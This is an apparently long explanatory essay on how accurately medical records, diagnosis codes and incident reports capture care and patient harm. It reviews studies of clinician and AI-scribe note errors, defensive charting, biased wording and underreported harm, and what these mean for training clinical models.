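*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) found that omissions were as much of a problem as unsupported entries. The researchers filmed 49 primary care visits with 11 clinicians of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and two reviewers compared each transcript with the note. Nearly half of the notes referred to something that should have been in the transcript but wasn't. When the clinician raised a psychosocial issue, such as whether the patient had enough to eat, 92% of notes included it, compared with 45% when the patient raised it. A model trained on such notes would underestimate hunger among the patients of clinicians who do not ask about it.

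Reviewers who had the transcript still rated the notes highly, averaging 4.6 out of 5 for internal consistency and 4.0 for accuracy. Someone reading only the note would have had little reason to doubt it.

Clinicians who know about the camera may take more care than usual. A 2020 study led by a different Weiner avoided this problem by sending actors with concealed recorders to doctors' offices. Eight actors played four scripted cases in 105 visits to 36 physicians. The notes left out 455 findings and falsely documented 181, or about four omissions and nearly two false entries per visit. Because the actors followed scripts, differences between the notes came mostly from the doctors.

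Omissions also outnumbered errors on hospital wards in Australia. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 encounters on surgical ward rounds, where a senior surgeon usually leads the discussion and an intern writes the note. A senior clinician first marked the points in each transcript that would affect the patient's progress if left unrecorded. The notes recorded 67.6% of these 1,230 major points correctly, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said, "I still feel nauseous", but the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". In another case, the surgeon wanted a urinary catheter removed, but the note recorded that it should stay.

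Neither mistake seems likely to help anyone in court or raise a payment. Treloar and colleagues suggest more ordinary causes, such as interruptions, lack of time and misunderstanding. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% for one intern to 88.9% for another, and interns with more months of experience did no better. The recording rate can therefore vary between two patients on the same ward just because different people wrote their notes.

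An older review of the evidence, *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, covers studies that yield both *s* and *f*. One of them compared medical records with audio recordings of visits:

| Action by the doctor | Recording rate *s* | False recording rate *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to stop smoking | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Counselling about alcohol | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Measuring blood pressure | 0.83 | 0.07 |

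If doctors advised 50 of 100 smokers to quit, records with these rates would show the advice for about 16. A model trained on them would underestimate how often doctors advise smokers to quit and overestimate how often they examine ears. The records probably differ in this way because a template can fill in a normal examination with one click, whereas the doctor has to remember to write down a conversation. The rates varied widely between studies. When actors reported what happened, records omitted 30% of the necessary actions that doctors had taken and listed 36% of those they had not taken.

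### Why a recording does not reveal the motive

A recording can show that a doctor never looked in a patient's ears, but not why the note describes them. The doctor may have been thinking of a possible lawsuit or of the bill, since Medicare began tying payment to documentation in 1995, or she may have clicked on a template in a hurry. All three would produce the same sentence in the note. Clinicians' own accounts of their reasons come from surveys and malpractice claims.

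Berdahl and colleagues chose two hospitals partly to find out whether local billing pressure affected accuracy. The nine doctors documented visits in much the same way at both, which suggests that their habits did not depend on the hospital. But the researchers did not measure billing pressure at either hospital, and both belonged to the same training programme. Human scribes, who write the note while the doctor works, were present at nearly all visits at one hospital and none at the other. Observers confirmed 53.6% of examination entries in visits with a scribe and 52.8% in visits without one. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, but relieving doctors of the typing evidently did not make the notes accurate.

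VA clinicians earn salaries rather than a fee for each visit, yet nearly half of the VA notes that Weiner and colleagues studied contained unverifiable material. They consider templates a likely cause. This finding is a reason to doubt that billing explains all unsupported text. The study can't rule out billing as a cause elsewhere, because it had no comparison group of clinicians who earn fees.

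The samples are also too small and unrepresentative for a national estimate. Residents may write differently from senior doctors, and all nine in the emergency study came from one programme. Student observers may have missed a quick glance that an experienced doctor would count as an examination, or a question asked while they were out of the room, which would make the notes seem less accurate than they were. The doctors knew they were being observed and may have examined patients more thoroughly than usual, which could make their notes seem more accurate than they normally are. The visits also took place before Medicare relaxed its documentation rules for office visits in 2021.

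### What patients find in their own notes

Patients were present at the visit and can easily check the note. *Whom Should We Regard as Responsible for Health Record Inaccuracies* (Akgün and Feder, 2025) cites a survey of 22,889 US patients who had read their notes. Of these, 4,830 (21%) reported a mistake, and 42% of those who reported one called it serious, which is about one in eleven of all respondents.

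This sample is far larger than that of any recording study, but patients' reports are a weaker measure of errors. Patients who found a mistake may have been more likely to answer, and some will have misunderstood a medical term. Patients may also overlook a false entry that seems harmless, such as a normal examination result for a body part that gave them no trouble. The emergency study found false entries mostly in such places, so patients' reports could miss many of them.

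### AI scribes and the same test

AI scribes make it much easier to compare notes with visits, because the software needs a recording or a transcript to write the note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The researchers wrote 40 of the consultations themselves, and the rest were recordings of UK and US visits, many with actors as patients. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and two more AI reviewers tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived this review. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

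Some of the errors resemble those in notes by human doctors. In ten consultations without a physical examination, such as telephone calls, two of the products recorded the patient's own account as examination findings. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the visit. AI scribes have no legal or financial motive for such errors. Their underlying models may have learned from notes in which the examination section is nearly always filled in, but the audit did not test this explanation, and a template that requires an examination section could have the same effect.

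The products had no access to patient records, which probably increased the number of invented names and dates. Without those two kinds of error, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. The standard for counting an error made a much bigger difference. For a fifth of the notes, Fox and colleagues had one of the model reviewers judge the same suspected errors by a looser standard, which counted anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Any single error rate for AI scribes, or for doctors, therefore depends heavily on what the reviewers count as an error.

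Studies disagree about whether AI drafts are worse than notes written by people. In UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 30 blinded raters compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote from recordings of five standardised visits, and the human notes scored higher in every case. A small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found the reverse in 18 pairs of notes. The AI drafts averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, mainly because the drafts were more thorough and better organised, although the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate. Much of this disagreement may arise because the human note-takers in the first study worked from a recording with nothing else to do, while the clinicians in the second wrote their notes during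 an ordinary working day.

All of these studies examined drafts that clinicians had not yet corrected. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. Fox and colleagues report that the most common problem in that pilot was accidental omission, which occurred in 18% of the rated notes. The physicians could correct the errors they noticed, so the stored record should be better than the draft. However, their ratings depend on what they remembered of the visit.

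A scribe that only listens also misses what the doctor does without speaking. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts of 3,000 real US primary care visits with reference notes taken from the health record. The drafts contained less than half of the facts in the reference notes. A language model used to sort the missing facts by cause attributed 32% to examination findings and vital signs that nobody had spoken aloud, and 33% to details found only in the chart, such as drug doses.

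Cohen and colleagues treat the reference note as correct. If the doctors in their sample wrote notes as the emergency residents did, some of the findings that were never spoken aloud came from examinations that never took place, and these can't be told apart from examinations done in silence using an audio recording alone. An AI scribe that correctly left a patient's ears out of the note would be scored lower for the omission. Cohen and colleagues propose that the software ask the clinician short questions to fill the gaps, but a doctor who would have clicked the finding on a template could give the software the same answer.

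Some of these cases could be settled with video. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe that worked from video got 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated interviews about patients' medicines, and only 10 of those errors were omissions. The test did not include physical examinations.

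## What clinicians and malpractice claims say about defensive writing

*Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 qualitative studies of how the fear of lawsuits and complaints changes clinicians' work. Most of the studies were based on interviews with doctors, midwives or nurses. Participants mentioned extra documentation more than any other change. "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself," a midwife in New Zealand said. Participants named few treatments that they gave defensively, apart from caesarean sections. Seven of the studies came from the UK and only one from the United States, and ten dealt with childbirth, where a mistake can lead to very large compensation.

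Lawsuits, targets and official guidance all increased the paperwork, and clinicians tended to call all of it defensive. Danish family doctors complained of "limitless, meaningless documentation" that government policy required for quality appraisal, and singled out long lists of symptoms and signs that the patient did not have. In the study by Berdahl and colleagues, such lists were also the part of the US emergency notes that agreed least with the recordings. The same kind of text can therefore come from fear of lawsuits in one country and quality appraisal requirements in another.

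Clinicians' fear of lawsuits was often vague. Few participants in the studies that Lorenc and colleagues reviewed were thinking of a lawsuit of their own, and an obstetrician in Switzerland called defensive medicine a "scarecrow". Every family doctor in the Danish study had faced a patient complaint, but the complaints did not seem to be a major reason for changing how they practised. Fear had more effect on clinicians who expected no support from colleagues or their employer. If this is right, the number of lawsuits against a hospital is a poor guide to how defensively its staff write, and two wards under the same law could keep very different records.

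### What surveys measure

*Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 128 emergency specialists in Türkiye in spring 2026. In it, 110 (85.9%) agreed that they kept more detailed records, and 112 that they used more imaging. Only 21 had faced a malpractice lawsuit, but 100 had a colleague who had. Doctors who felt more anxious about malpractice tended to score higher on a scale of nine protective habits, including documentation (a moderate correlation of 0.38).

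Eren and Demir (2026), in *Defensive Nursing Practices Among Nurses Working in Private Hospitals*, analysed answers from 394 nurses in Türkiye, given in April 2023. Of these, 372 (94.4%) said they frequently or always kept medical records in more detail. That statement did not mention a motive, but 354 nurses also answered "frequently" or "always" to a statement about paying more attention to consent forms "to protect myself from claims of medical malpractice". Eren and Demir do not count detailed record-keeping as defensive in itself, because a nurse may do it for the patient's safety.

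*Nature, Characteristics, and Reported Experiences of Medical Malpractice Disputes Among Egyptian Physicians* (Hussein, Hany and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 586 physicians who had faced a lawsuit, a formal complaint or a threat over their care. The changes in practice they reported most often concerned documentation. Between 83% and 85% said they took care to record treatment, consent, and what they had told patients about results and risks. The survey did not include physicians without a dispute, so these habits may be just as common among other Egyptian doctors.

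In all three surveys, researchers recruited volunteers through professional or hospital networks, and nobody knows how many people ignored the invitation. Clinicians who worry about lawsuits were probably more likely to respond. A bigger problem is that none of the researchers looked at charts. The surveys gave no baseline for "more detailed," so a nurse who adds three accurate sentences gives the same answer as one who inserts a template. The surveys are good evidence that clinicians feel pressure to write more, but they can't show how much text the pressure adds or how much of that text is false.

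Fear can also change the wording of a report without making it longer. For *Sonographers’ perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation*, Watkin-Bennett and White (2026) interviewed six ultrasound specialists in the UK's National Health Service. All six said that fear of litigation influenced their work, and many felt pushed towards ambiguous wording. "If medical legal wasn’t an issue, I would be more decisive," one said. Six volunteers can't show how common this is, but radiologists recognise the habit. *The rules of actionable reporting*, a paper on radiology reports, distinguishes hedging to avoid commitment from honestly stating uncertainty, and cites evidence that hedging does not protect the writer from liability.

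Vague reports are a problem for anyone who takes training labels from them. Suppose a sonographer is sure that a lump is a harmless cyst but writes that cancer "cannot be excluded". Software that extracts diagnoses from reports may list the patient as a possible cancer case, which raises *f*. Or it may discard the report, which leaves fewer clear examples of cysts in the training data.

### What closed claims show

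Guarino and Tremont report in *The Critical Role of Clinical Documentation in Medical Liability* that 20% of more than 65,000 US malpractice cases that closed between 2014 and 2023, whatever their outcome, had documentation issues. The cases come from Candello, the data division of CRICO, which insures the Harvard medical community. Candello's database covers almost a third of US malpractice claims and lawsuits. In more than 30% of the cases with documentation issues, the record had too little about clinical findings, and in more than 10% it lacked the reasoning behind a decision.

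CRICO's *For the Record* (2024) reports that the odds of a payment were 140% higher in cases with documentation problems. In surgery, 53% of such cases ended in a payment, compared with 31% of the others. The notes can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because half of the cases with documentation problems involved severe injury or death, compared with 41% of the rest, and poor notes may go together with poor care. Similarly, an analyst at CRICO thinks illegible handwriting raises the odds of payment because doctors who write illegibly also tend to leave out findings and reasons.

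The 20% is a share of claims and does not estimate how many medical records are faulty. A claim begins with a patient who believes that care caused harm, and a lawyer then decides whether to take the case. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reports that lawyers often decide on the quality of the documentation alone, so charts with gaps are overrepresented in claims. If a lawyer declines a case because of a false sentence in the chart, the case never reaches a claims database. Claims are therefore much better evidence of what weakens a defence than of what successful defensive writing looks like.

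Ghaith and colleagues searched a legal database for US lawsuits in which documentation mattered. They chose cases to illustrate particular mistakes and warn that the cases may not be typical. In one, a doctor told a woman with shortness of breath and an abnormal blood test to go to the emergency department, but did not write this down. The woman went home and died of a blood clot in the lungs. Because the doctor could not show that she had given the advice, she settled for $2 million. A model trained on this chart would also have no record of the advice.

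In another case, an emergency doctor recorded a normal examination of a man with chest pain, who later died of internal bleeding. But the triage nurse had described him as "cool, moist, and mottled" on arrival, which suggests shock. The court accepted the family's argument that the doctor's examination was inaccurate and awarded them $800,000. Such a record contains both entries but not the verdict, so a model trained on it can't use the verdict to determine which entry is accurate.

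Lawyers also look for conflicts of this kind in parts of the note unrelated to the injury. A templated entry that an amputee "moves all 4 extremities" can make the doctor seem careless to a jury. Padding meant to protect the doctor can therefore weaken the defence. Most such entries never come up in court, however, because nobody sues over a skipped ear examination that made no difference.

### Altered records

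Some doctors change the record after they learn that a patient was harmed. Ghaith and colleagues describe a doctor who saw a five-week-old baby with a fever twice in one day and sent the baby home both times without proper tests. A third visit revealed meningitis, and the baby suffered permanent damage. The doctor then altered the charts of the first two visits to hide the fever. The court awarded $20 million.

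After a patient died of a blood clot, a second doctor added to the chart that the patient had declined a heart tracing, that the cough had been productive and that the doctor had examined the calf. Ghaith and colleagues accept that these statements may have been true, but the timing made them look like a cover-up, and the case settled for $3 million.

Electronic records store the time of nearly every change, and Guarino and Tremont note that the audit trail also keeps the original version. A doctor who alters a record can lose the licence to practise, and some insurers refuse to pay. These penalties are strong deterrents, but lawsuits can't show how often alterations happen, because lawyers usually have no reason to check the edit history until somebody sues.

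A model trained on a chart's current text, without its edit history, would learn from the altered version. In the first case, it would learn that a baby without a fever developed meningitis. A few charts like this would make little difference among millions, but they would come from the cases a safety model most needs to learn from, those in which a doctor missed something serious.

### What insurers advise clinicians to write

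Malpractice insurers use their claims to teach clinicians how to write notes. CRICO advises them to explain the reasoning behind a decision, describe the consent discussion, record harm promptly and factually, and copy less text from earlier notes. It also advises them to record follow-up instructions and note when a patient does not follow advice. In the podcast episode *Documentation Benchmark*, CRICO staff add that clinicians should correct a record only through a clearly marked addendum, and should not judge patients or blame colleagues. Copic, another US insurer, gives much the same advice in *Tipping the Scales*.

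Most of this advice would make records more accurate. But it also tells clinicians to document patients' lapses and to avoid blaming colleagues, and together these could bias the records. Suppose one patient faints after skipping her tablets and another faints after a nurse gives a double dose. A clinician who follows the advice will write down the skipped tablets. She should also record the second fainting factually, but she may leave out the nurse's mistake because naming it could look like blaming a colleague. If many clinicians did this, the recording rate *s* would be higher for harm that patients cause themselves than for harm caused by staff, and a model would underestimate harm caused by staff. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

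Insurers agree less on how much to write. One of CRICO's claims representatives told Guarino and Tremont, "The more detailed your note, the better your defense." But in an April 2026 article, CRICO argued that templates and copied text make notes longer and the reasoning harder to find. In its view, a good note records what the clinician thought was happening, which options they considered, what they discussed with the patient and why they chose one course. Such a note helps the next clinician and is the best defence.

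CRICO has no data on patients' health to support this claim, and as an insurer, it benefits from notes that are easier to defend. Successfully defending a case cost it and other insurers an average of $67,000 when there were documentation problems and $44,000 when there were none. Still, the lawsuits that Ghaith and colleagues collected show how much care can depend on an accurate record. In one, a transcription service typed 80 units of insulin instead of 8 in a discharge summary, and the patient died. In another, a woman with low potassium received printed instructions for high potassium. Her doctor had told her to take more of her supplement, but she followed the printed instructions and took less, and her heart stopped at home.

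A few clinicians in the interviews Lorenc and colleagues reviewed also said the thought of complaints had made them explain more to patients and take more care over consent. It would therefore be a mistake to remove from the training data everything clinicians wrote with a lawyer in mind.

### Doubt and blame in the notes

Clinicians also have legal reasons to follow the advice to avoid judgmental language. Ghaith and colleagues describe a woman who lost the chance of life insurance because a physician had recorded a history of substance abuse. She denied it and provided proof, but the entry, a false positive in the formula's terms, stayed in her chart until she sued and won $1.5 million.

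In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 13,065,081 notes from a US health system for words that cast doubt on the patient. These included "claims" and "insists", when they implied disbelief, and "poor historian", a doctor's term for a patient who gives an unreliable account. Such language appeared in 0.82% of notes. After adjustment for factors such as age, insurance, mental illness and drug use, notes on Black patients had 29% higher odds of containing it than notes on white patients, and 18% lower odds of containing a remark that supported the patient's credibility, such as "good historian".

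The share of notes that express doubt depends heavily on what researchers count as doubt. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, used a broader definition and found doubt in most of 54,936 hospital admission notes. They discuss words such as "denies" and "complains", which doctors learn as ordinary medical style and may not regard as disparaging. Notes on Black patients were again more likely to contain such language.

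For *Negative Patient Descriptors* (2022), Sun, Oliwa and colleagues searched 40,113 notes from a Chicago medical centre for 15 descriptors and trained a model to decide whether each use was negative. The odds of having at least one negative descriptor in their notes were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. Across all contexts, the most common descriptor was "refused", followed by "adherent" and "compliant", each counted together with its negative forms.

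Insurers recommend recording when a patient does not follow advice, and these are the words a clinician would use to do so. Neither Beach and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues measured whether fear of liability influenced the wording. A doctor may write "refused" because the patient did refuse, because she wants proof that she offered the treatment, or because she has a low opinion of the patient. These reasons can combine if doctors protect themselves more carefully against patients they distrust. To separate them, researchers would need recordings of the visits, or notes from before and after a change in malpractice law.

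The studies also can't show whether the groups differed in behaviour or only in what clinicians wrote. Sun and colleagues point out that lack of money or distrust of medicine can keep patients from following a treatment, and that calling them "noncompliant" blames them for it. But as the example of the two wards suggests, recording alone could produce a gap if clinicians wrote down missed doses more often for one group than the other.

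Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians who read a hypothetical note with stigmatising language viewed the patient's pain more negatively and planned less aggressive treatment for it. They also cite a finding that staff typed only 18% of the text in hospital progress notes and mostly imported the rest from earlier documents. One doctor's remark can therefore appear many times in a chart, and a model trained on that chart may treat the copies as separate observations.

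### When patients can read their notes

Patients in a growing number of countries can now read their notes online, which gives clinicians another reason to choose their words carefully. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* (Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad et al., 2025) reviews 42 studies of what happened after patients gained access, 23 of them from the United States. Some clinicians said they had stopped using words such as "difficult" and "noncompliant", which may reduce the kind of language that Sun and colleagues counted.

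Others said they now left things out. Depending on the study, between 15% and 52% of clinicians reported writing less candidly. They withheld tentative diagnoses, especially of serious illness, as well as concerns and "gut feelings" that could have helped the next clinician. Some kept private notes, known as shadow records, outside the shared file. Legal concerns were one of several reasons, along with sparing patients needless worry, avoiding offence and protecting their own reputation.

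Here too, most of the evidence is what clinicians say about their own writing. Only 8 of the 42 studies analysed notes, and their results conflict. Two found that progress notes became longer, while another found a brief, insignificant increase followed by a decline. In two studies, fewer clinicians reported becoming less candid than had expected to. One analysis of notes fits the reports that clinicians leave suspicions out. After patients gained access to their notes, "concerning for", which doctors often use to introduce a suspected diagnosis, became less common, and "improving" became more common.

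Leaving doctors' suspicions out of records would most affect models that try to detect disease early. Suppose a doctor suspects cancer in March, orders a scan and writes only "follow-up in six weeks", and a biopsy confirms the cancer in May. The record contains the scan and the diagnosis, but not the observation that first worried the doctor. A model trained on many such records would have less chance to learn which early signs doctors notice, even if every diagnosis was correct.

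## Patient harm that never reaches the record

To measure what share of patient harm the record omits, researchers need a count of harm that doesn't depend on staff reporting it, which surveys and lawsuits can't provide. Harm gets a diagnosis code only if someone notices it and mentions it in the chart, and a coder then finds it in the notes and chooses a code for it. It appears in an incident report only if someone notices it and files one. A model that takes its labels from codes or incident reports therefore learns only about harm that was coded or reported.

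### Finding harm in a chart

Most independent counts of patient harm come from trigger-based chart review. A trigger is an entry that often accompanies harm, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or a dose of an antidote. Nurses or pharmacists search the charts of discharged patients for triggers, and when they find one, they read further to check whether care harmed the patient. A physician makes the final judgement. The method can find harm that nobody described as harm. If a patient on a blood thinner bled and the doctor stopped the drug, reviewers can count an adverse event even if no sentence in the chart connects the bleeding to the drug.

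These reviews find a lot of harm. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates, Levine and colleagues, 2023) used triggers to review a random sample of 2018 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals. According to NEJM Journal Watch, nearly 24% of about 2,800 admissions involved at least one adverse event, and nearly a third of the 978 events were serious. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG, 2022) found harm in 25% of Medicare patients who were in hospital in October 2018.

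Reviewers agree less on how much of the harm better care would have prevented. They judged 23% of the harm preventable in the Massachusetts study and 43% in the inspector general's study of Medicare patients. Medicare patients are older, which may explain part of the gap, but the reviewers may also have applied different standards. Harm is therefore easier to label consistently than error.

### Harm that the chart omits

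Chart review can't find harm that left no trace in the chart, so some researchers have asked patients. In a Massachusetts study led by Joel Weissman, physicians used parallel methods to review the charts of 998 recently discharged patients and interviews with them. They found at least one adverse event in 23% of the patients from the interviews and in 11% from the charts. According to AHRQ's *Patients reveal adverse events in the hospital that are not documented*, 21 of the events found only through interviews were serious and preventable. In nine of these, symptoms appeared after the patient had gone home, so hospital staff could have recorded at most 12.

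Patients can be wrong about what happened to them. AHRQ's patient safety site, PSNet, describes a study of more than 2,000 discharged patients in which physicians accepted over 70% of the adverse events patients reported. The result also depends on when researchers ask. In AHRQ's *Hospitalized patients can help improve patient safety by identifying medical errors*, Weingart and colleagues interviewed patients at a Boston teaching hospital about problems during their stay and counted nearly 9 adverse events per 100 admissions to the medical unit.

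Interviews can also miss the cause of harm. A patient who fainted after a double dose of a blood pressure drug may remember fainting but has no way to know about the dose. If the nurse did not write it down, neither the interview nor the record would reveal the cause.

### Incident reports miss most of the harm in charts

Four studies started from a count of harm and then checked how much of it had reached the hospitals' reporting systems.

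For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), physicians reviewed the charts of a random sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, and the inspector general asked each hospital whether staff had reported the events the physicians found. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) repeated the study for patients discharged in October 2018. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared methods of finding harm in 795 admissions to three US hospitals that had invested heavily in safety. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,375 charts from 14 Dutch hospitals with staff incident reports, patients' complaints and legal claims.

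| Study | Harm counted | Where researchers looked for it | Recording rate *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | 293 events, 2008 | Incident reporting systems | 0.14 |
| HHS OIG | 266 events, 2018 | Incident reports and other hospital surveillance | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | 498 events, 2004 | Incident reports, complaints and claims | 0.04 |
| Classen and colleagues | 393 events, 2004 | Incident reports | 0.01 |

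The 2018 rate is a range because hospitals missed 49% of the events and may or may not have captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspector general sees signs of improvement since 2008. However, hospitals found many of the captured events by reviewing charts (54%) or with real-time monitoring systems (40%), so the higher rate isn't evidence that staff had become more willing to report harm.

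The lowest rates in the table may be somewhat too low. The inspector general first asked hospitals for reports two years after the events, and acknowledges that some hospitals may have withheld reports because they feared liability. In the study by Classen and colleagues, the counts for the three methods add up to 393, the total number of events found. Either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers credited each event to only one method. In the second case, incident reports may have contained more than the four events listed.

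Staff in the 14 Dutch hospitals filed 5,592 usable incident reports for 2004, but they reported only ten of the adverse events that the chart reviewers found. Incident reports also cover near misses and departures from procedure, so a large number of reports does not mean that a hospital records most of the harm to its patients.

Most of the harm in these four studies had left signs in the chart. Much unreported harm is therefore in the record as laboratory results, stopped drugs and extra days in hospital, but no entry identifies it as harm. A model that reads the whole chart has access to these signs.

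Serious harm also goes unreported. In the 2008 sample, staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed a patient or caused permanent disability. The unreported deaths included four from bleeding caused by blood-thinning drugs. In the 2018 sample, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

Whether staff reported an event depended more on the type of harm. In 2008, they reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment and is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas an infection develops over days and could have several causes. A model trained on these reports would learn that falls are a major danger in hospitals and that catheters are nearly harmless.

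Hospitals report few patient harm events to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) followed the 94 events that hospitals had captured in the 2018 sample. Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and they reported five. Two of the ten unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. The inspector general did not count reports to patient safety organisations, because federal law protects that information.

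### Diagnosis codes and false positives

Classen and colleagues measured both *s* and *f* for diagnosis codes at one of their three hospitals, where a physician-led team examined everything on file about each sampled patient. They compared this review with two code-based methods of finding harm, AHRQ's Patient Safety Indicators and a broader set of codes developed in Utah and Missouri.

| Source of the label | Recording rate *s* | False recording rate *f* |
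|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety Indicators | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Utah/Missouri codes | 0.466 | 0.099 |
| Incident reports | 0 | 0 |

About a third of the patients in the three hospitals suffered harm. At that rate, the Utah/Missouri codes would label about 22 of every 100 patients as harmed, about 7 of them wrongly. The narrower indicators would label only 3 of every 100, 1 of them wrongly. A developer who switches to the broader codes would therefore find many more cases of harm, but a positive label would not be much more reliable.

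These rates come from one hospital in 2004, before Medicare began tracking hospital-acquired conditions, and coding may have improved or worsened since. They matter most for event models such as Comet, which do not learn from notes. Such a model could learn some signs of harm from laboratory results, but its forecasts of coded complications would inherit the errors in the codes.

### Serious falls in nursing homes

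When a nursing home resident falls and breaks a hip, the hospital codes the fracture on its insurance claim. The nursing home has to report the fall in the Minimum Data Set, a standard assessment of each resident that staff complete and send to Medicare. Medicare uses these assessments to calculate the fall rates on Care Compare, a public website that rates nursing homes.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) linked the two records and identified 42,236 falls with major injury and a hospital stay among Medicare-enrolled residents between July 2022 and June 2023. Nursing homes had left 18,369 of them out of their assessments, so *s* was 0.57. The researchers counted only falls that hospitals had coded and acknowledge that hospital claims may miss some.

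Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, used the same approach for 2011 to 2017. Among long-stay residents of 13,179 nursing homes, the assessments included 60.0% of 98,669 serious falls and 67.7% of 39,894 severe pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying or sitting in one position for too long. A 2020 study led by Sanghavi had put the share for falls at 58%. HHS OIG (2026) cites its 2023 finding that agencies caring for people at home had not accurately reported 55% of the serious falls in hospital claims.

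Codes are the better record here, but the coded indicators missed most harm in the hospital that Classen and colleagues studied. One likely reason is that a hospital needs the fracture code to justify its payment and has no reason to hide a fall that happened elsewhere. Codes may be more reliable for harm that the coding institution did not cause.

### Why staff do not report harm

The inspector general asked hospitals to explain each event their systems had missed, and the table groups their answers. The columns can't be compared directly because the 2008 figures are shares of all harm in the sample, while the 2018 figures, from Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, are shares of missed harm only.

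| Explanation | 2008 events | 2018 events |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed: the harm looked like the disease or appeared after discharge | 5% | 24% |
| Staff did not judge it to be reportable harm: it was a known side effect, minor, common, or involved no visible error | 47% | 46% |
| Hospital rules or practice did not require a report | 9% | 16% |
| Staff should have reported it but did not | 25% | 8% |

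Fierce Healthcare gives 18% rather than 16% for the third explanation in 2018. The last row includes lack of time. For 2008, administrators suspected that staff were too busy or assumed a colleague would file the report, but did not estimate how often either happened.

The most common explanation for unreported harm is that staff have a narrow idea of harm. Many think incident reports are for mistakes, but a patient can be harmed without any mistake, for example by reacting badly to the right drug at the right dose. None of the hospitals that the inspector general interviewed for the 2012 report kept a list of events that staff had to report. In the later study, several hospitals required reports only for harm that led to serious injury or death.

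These explanations come from administrators, who were often guessing at what someone else had thought years earlier and who had a reason to prefer an innocent explanation. However, the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient safety agency, agrees with them. It says that fear of consequences keeps some staff from reporting, but that staff far more often do not see the harm or recognise it as reportable.

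### How strong is the evidence of concealment?

Neither the 2012 report nor Becker's list for the later study includes concealment among the reasons. That proves little, since few administrators would give a federal inspector that reason. The pattern of missing events is better evidence.

The pattern in hospitals does not suggest that concealment is the main reason harm goes unreported. If staff mostly hid their mistakes, the events they reported should be the ones nobody could have prevented. In the Dutch study, reported events scored an average of 4.6 on a six-point scale of preventability, compared with 3.0 for unreported events, though staff had reported only ten. Medicare's penalties are also unlikely to explain much of the underreporting. According to Medical Xpress (2022), only 5% of the harm that the inspector general found in the 2018 sample would count towards the programme that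 cuts payments to the worst-performing hospitals. Hospitals missed only 4 of the 13 hospital-acquired conditions in that sample, a smaller share than for harm in general.

Hospitals' reports to outside bodies give more reason for suspicion. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because its staff considered it present on admission, but the inspector general's physicians found that it had developed more than three days into the stay. The mistake favoured the hospital, though the inspector general blamed confusion over the rules. A single case can't show whether that explanation is right.

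Nursing homes have a clearer motive to leave out falls, because families can see their fall rates online. The inspector general found that homes with the lowest published rates had failed to report almost two-thirds of the serious falls that appeared in hospital claims, compared with about a third for homes with the highest rates. In one home with more than 200 beds and the top overall rating, 13 residents had falls that led to major injury and a hospital stay, and staff reported three of them. For-profit homes failed to report 45% of serious falls, nonprofit homes 39% and government homes 33%.

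This pattern arises partly because the published rate is calculated from the falls that a home reports, so omitting falls lowers a home's rate whether its staff are dishonest, badly trained or overworked. The inspector general did not try to determine why homes failed to report falls. The share of falls that went unreported ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, and the inspector general thinks this variation may reflect differences in training and inspections.

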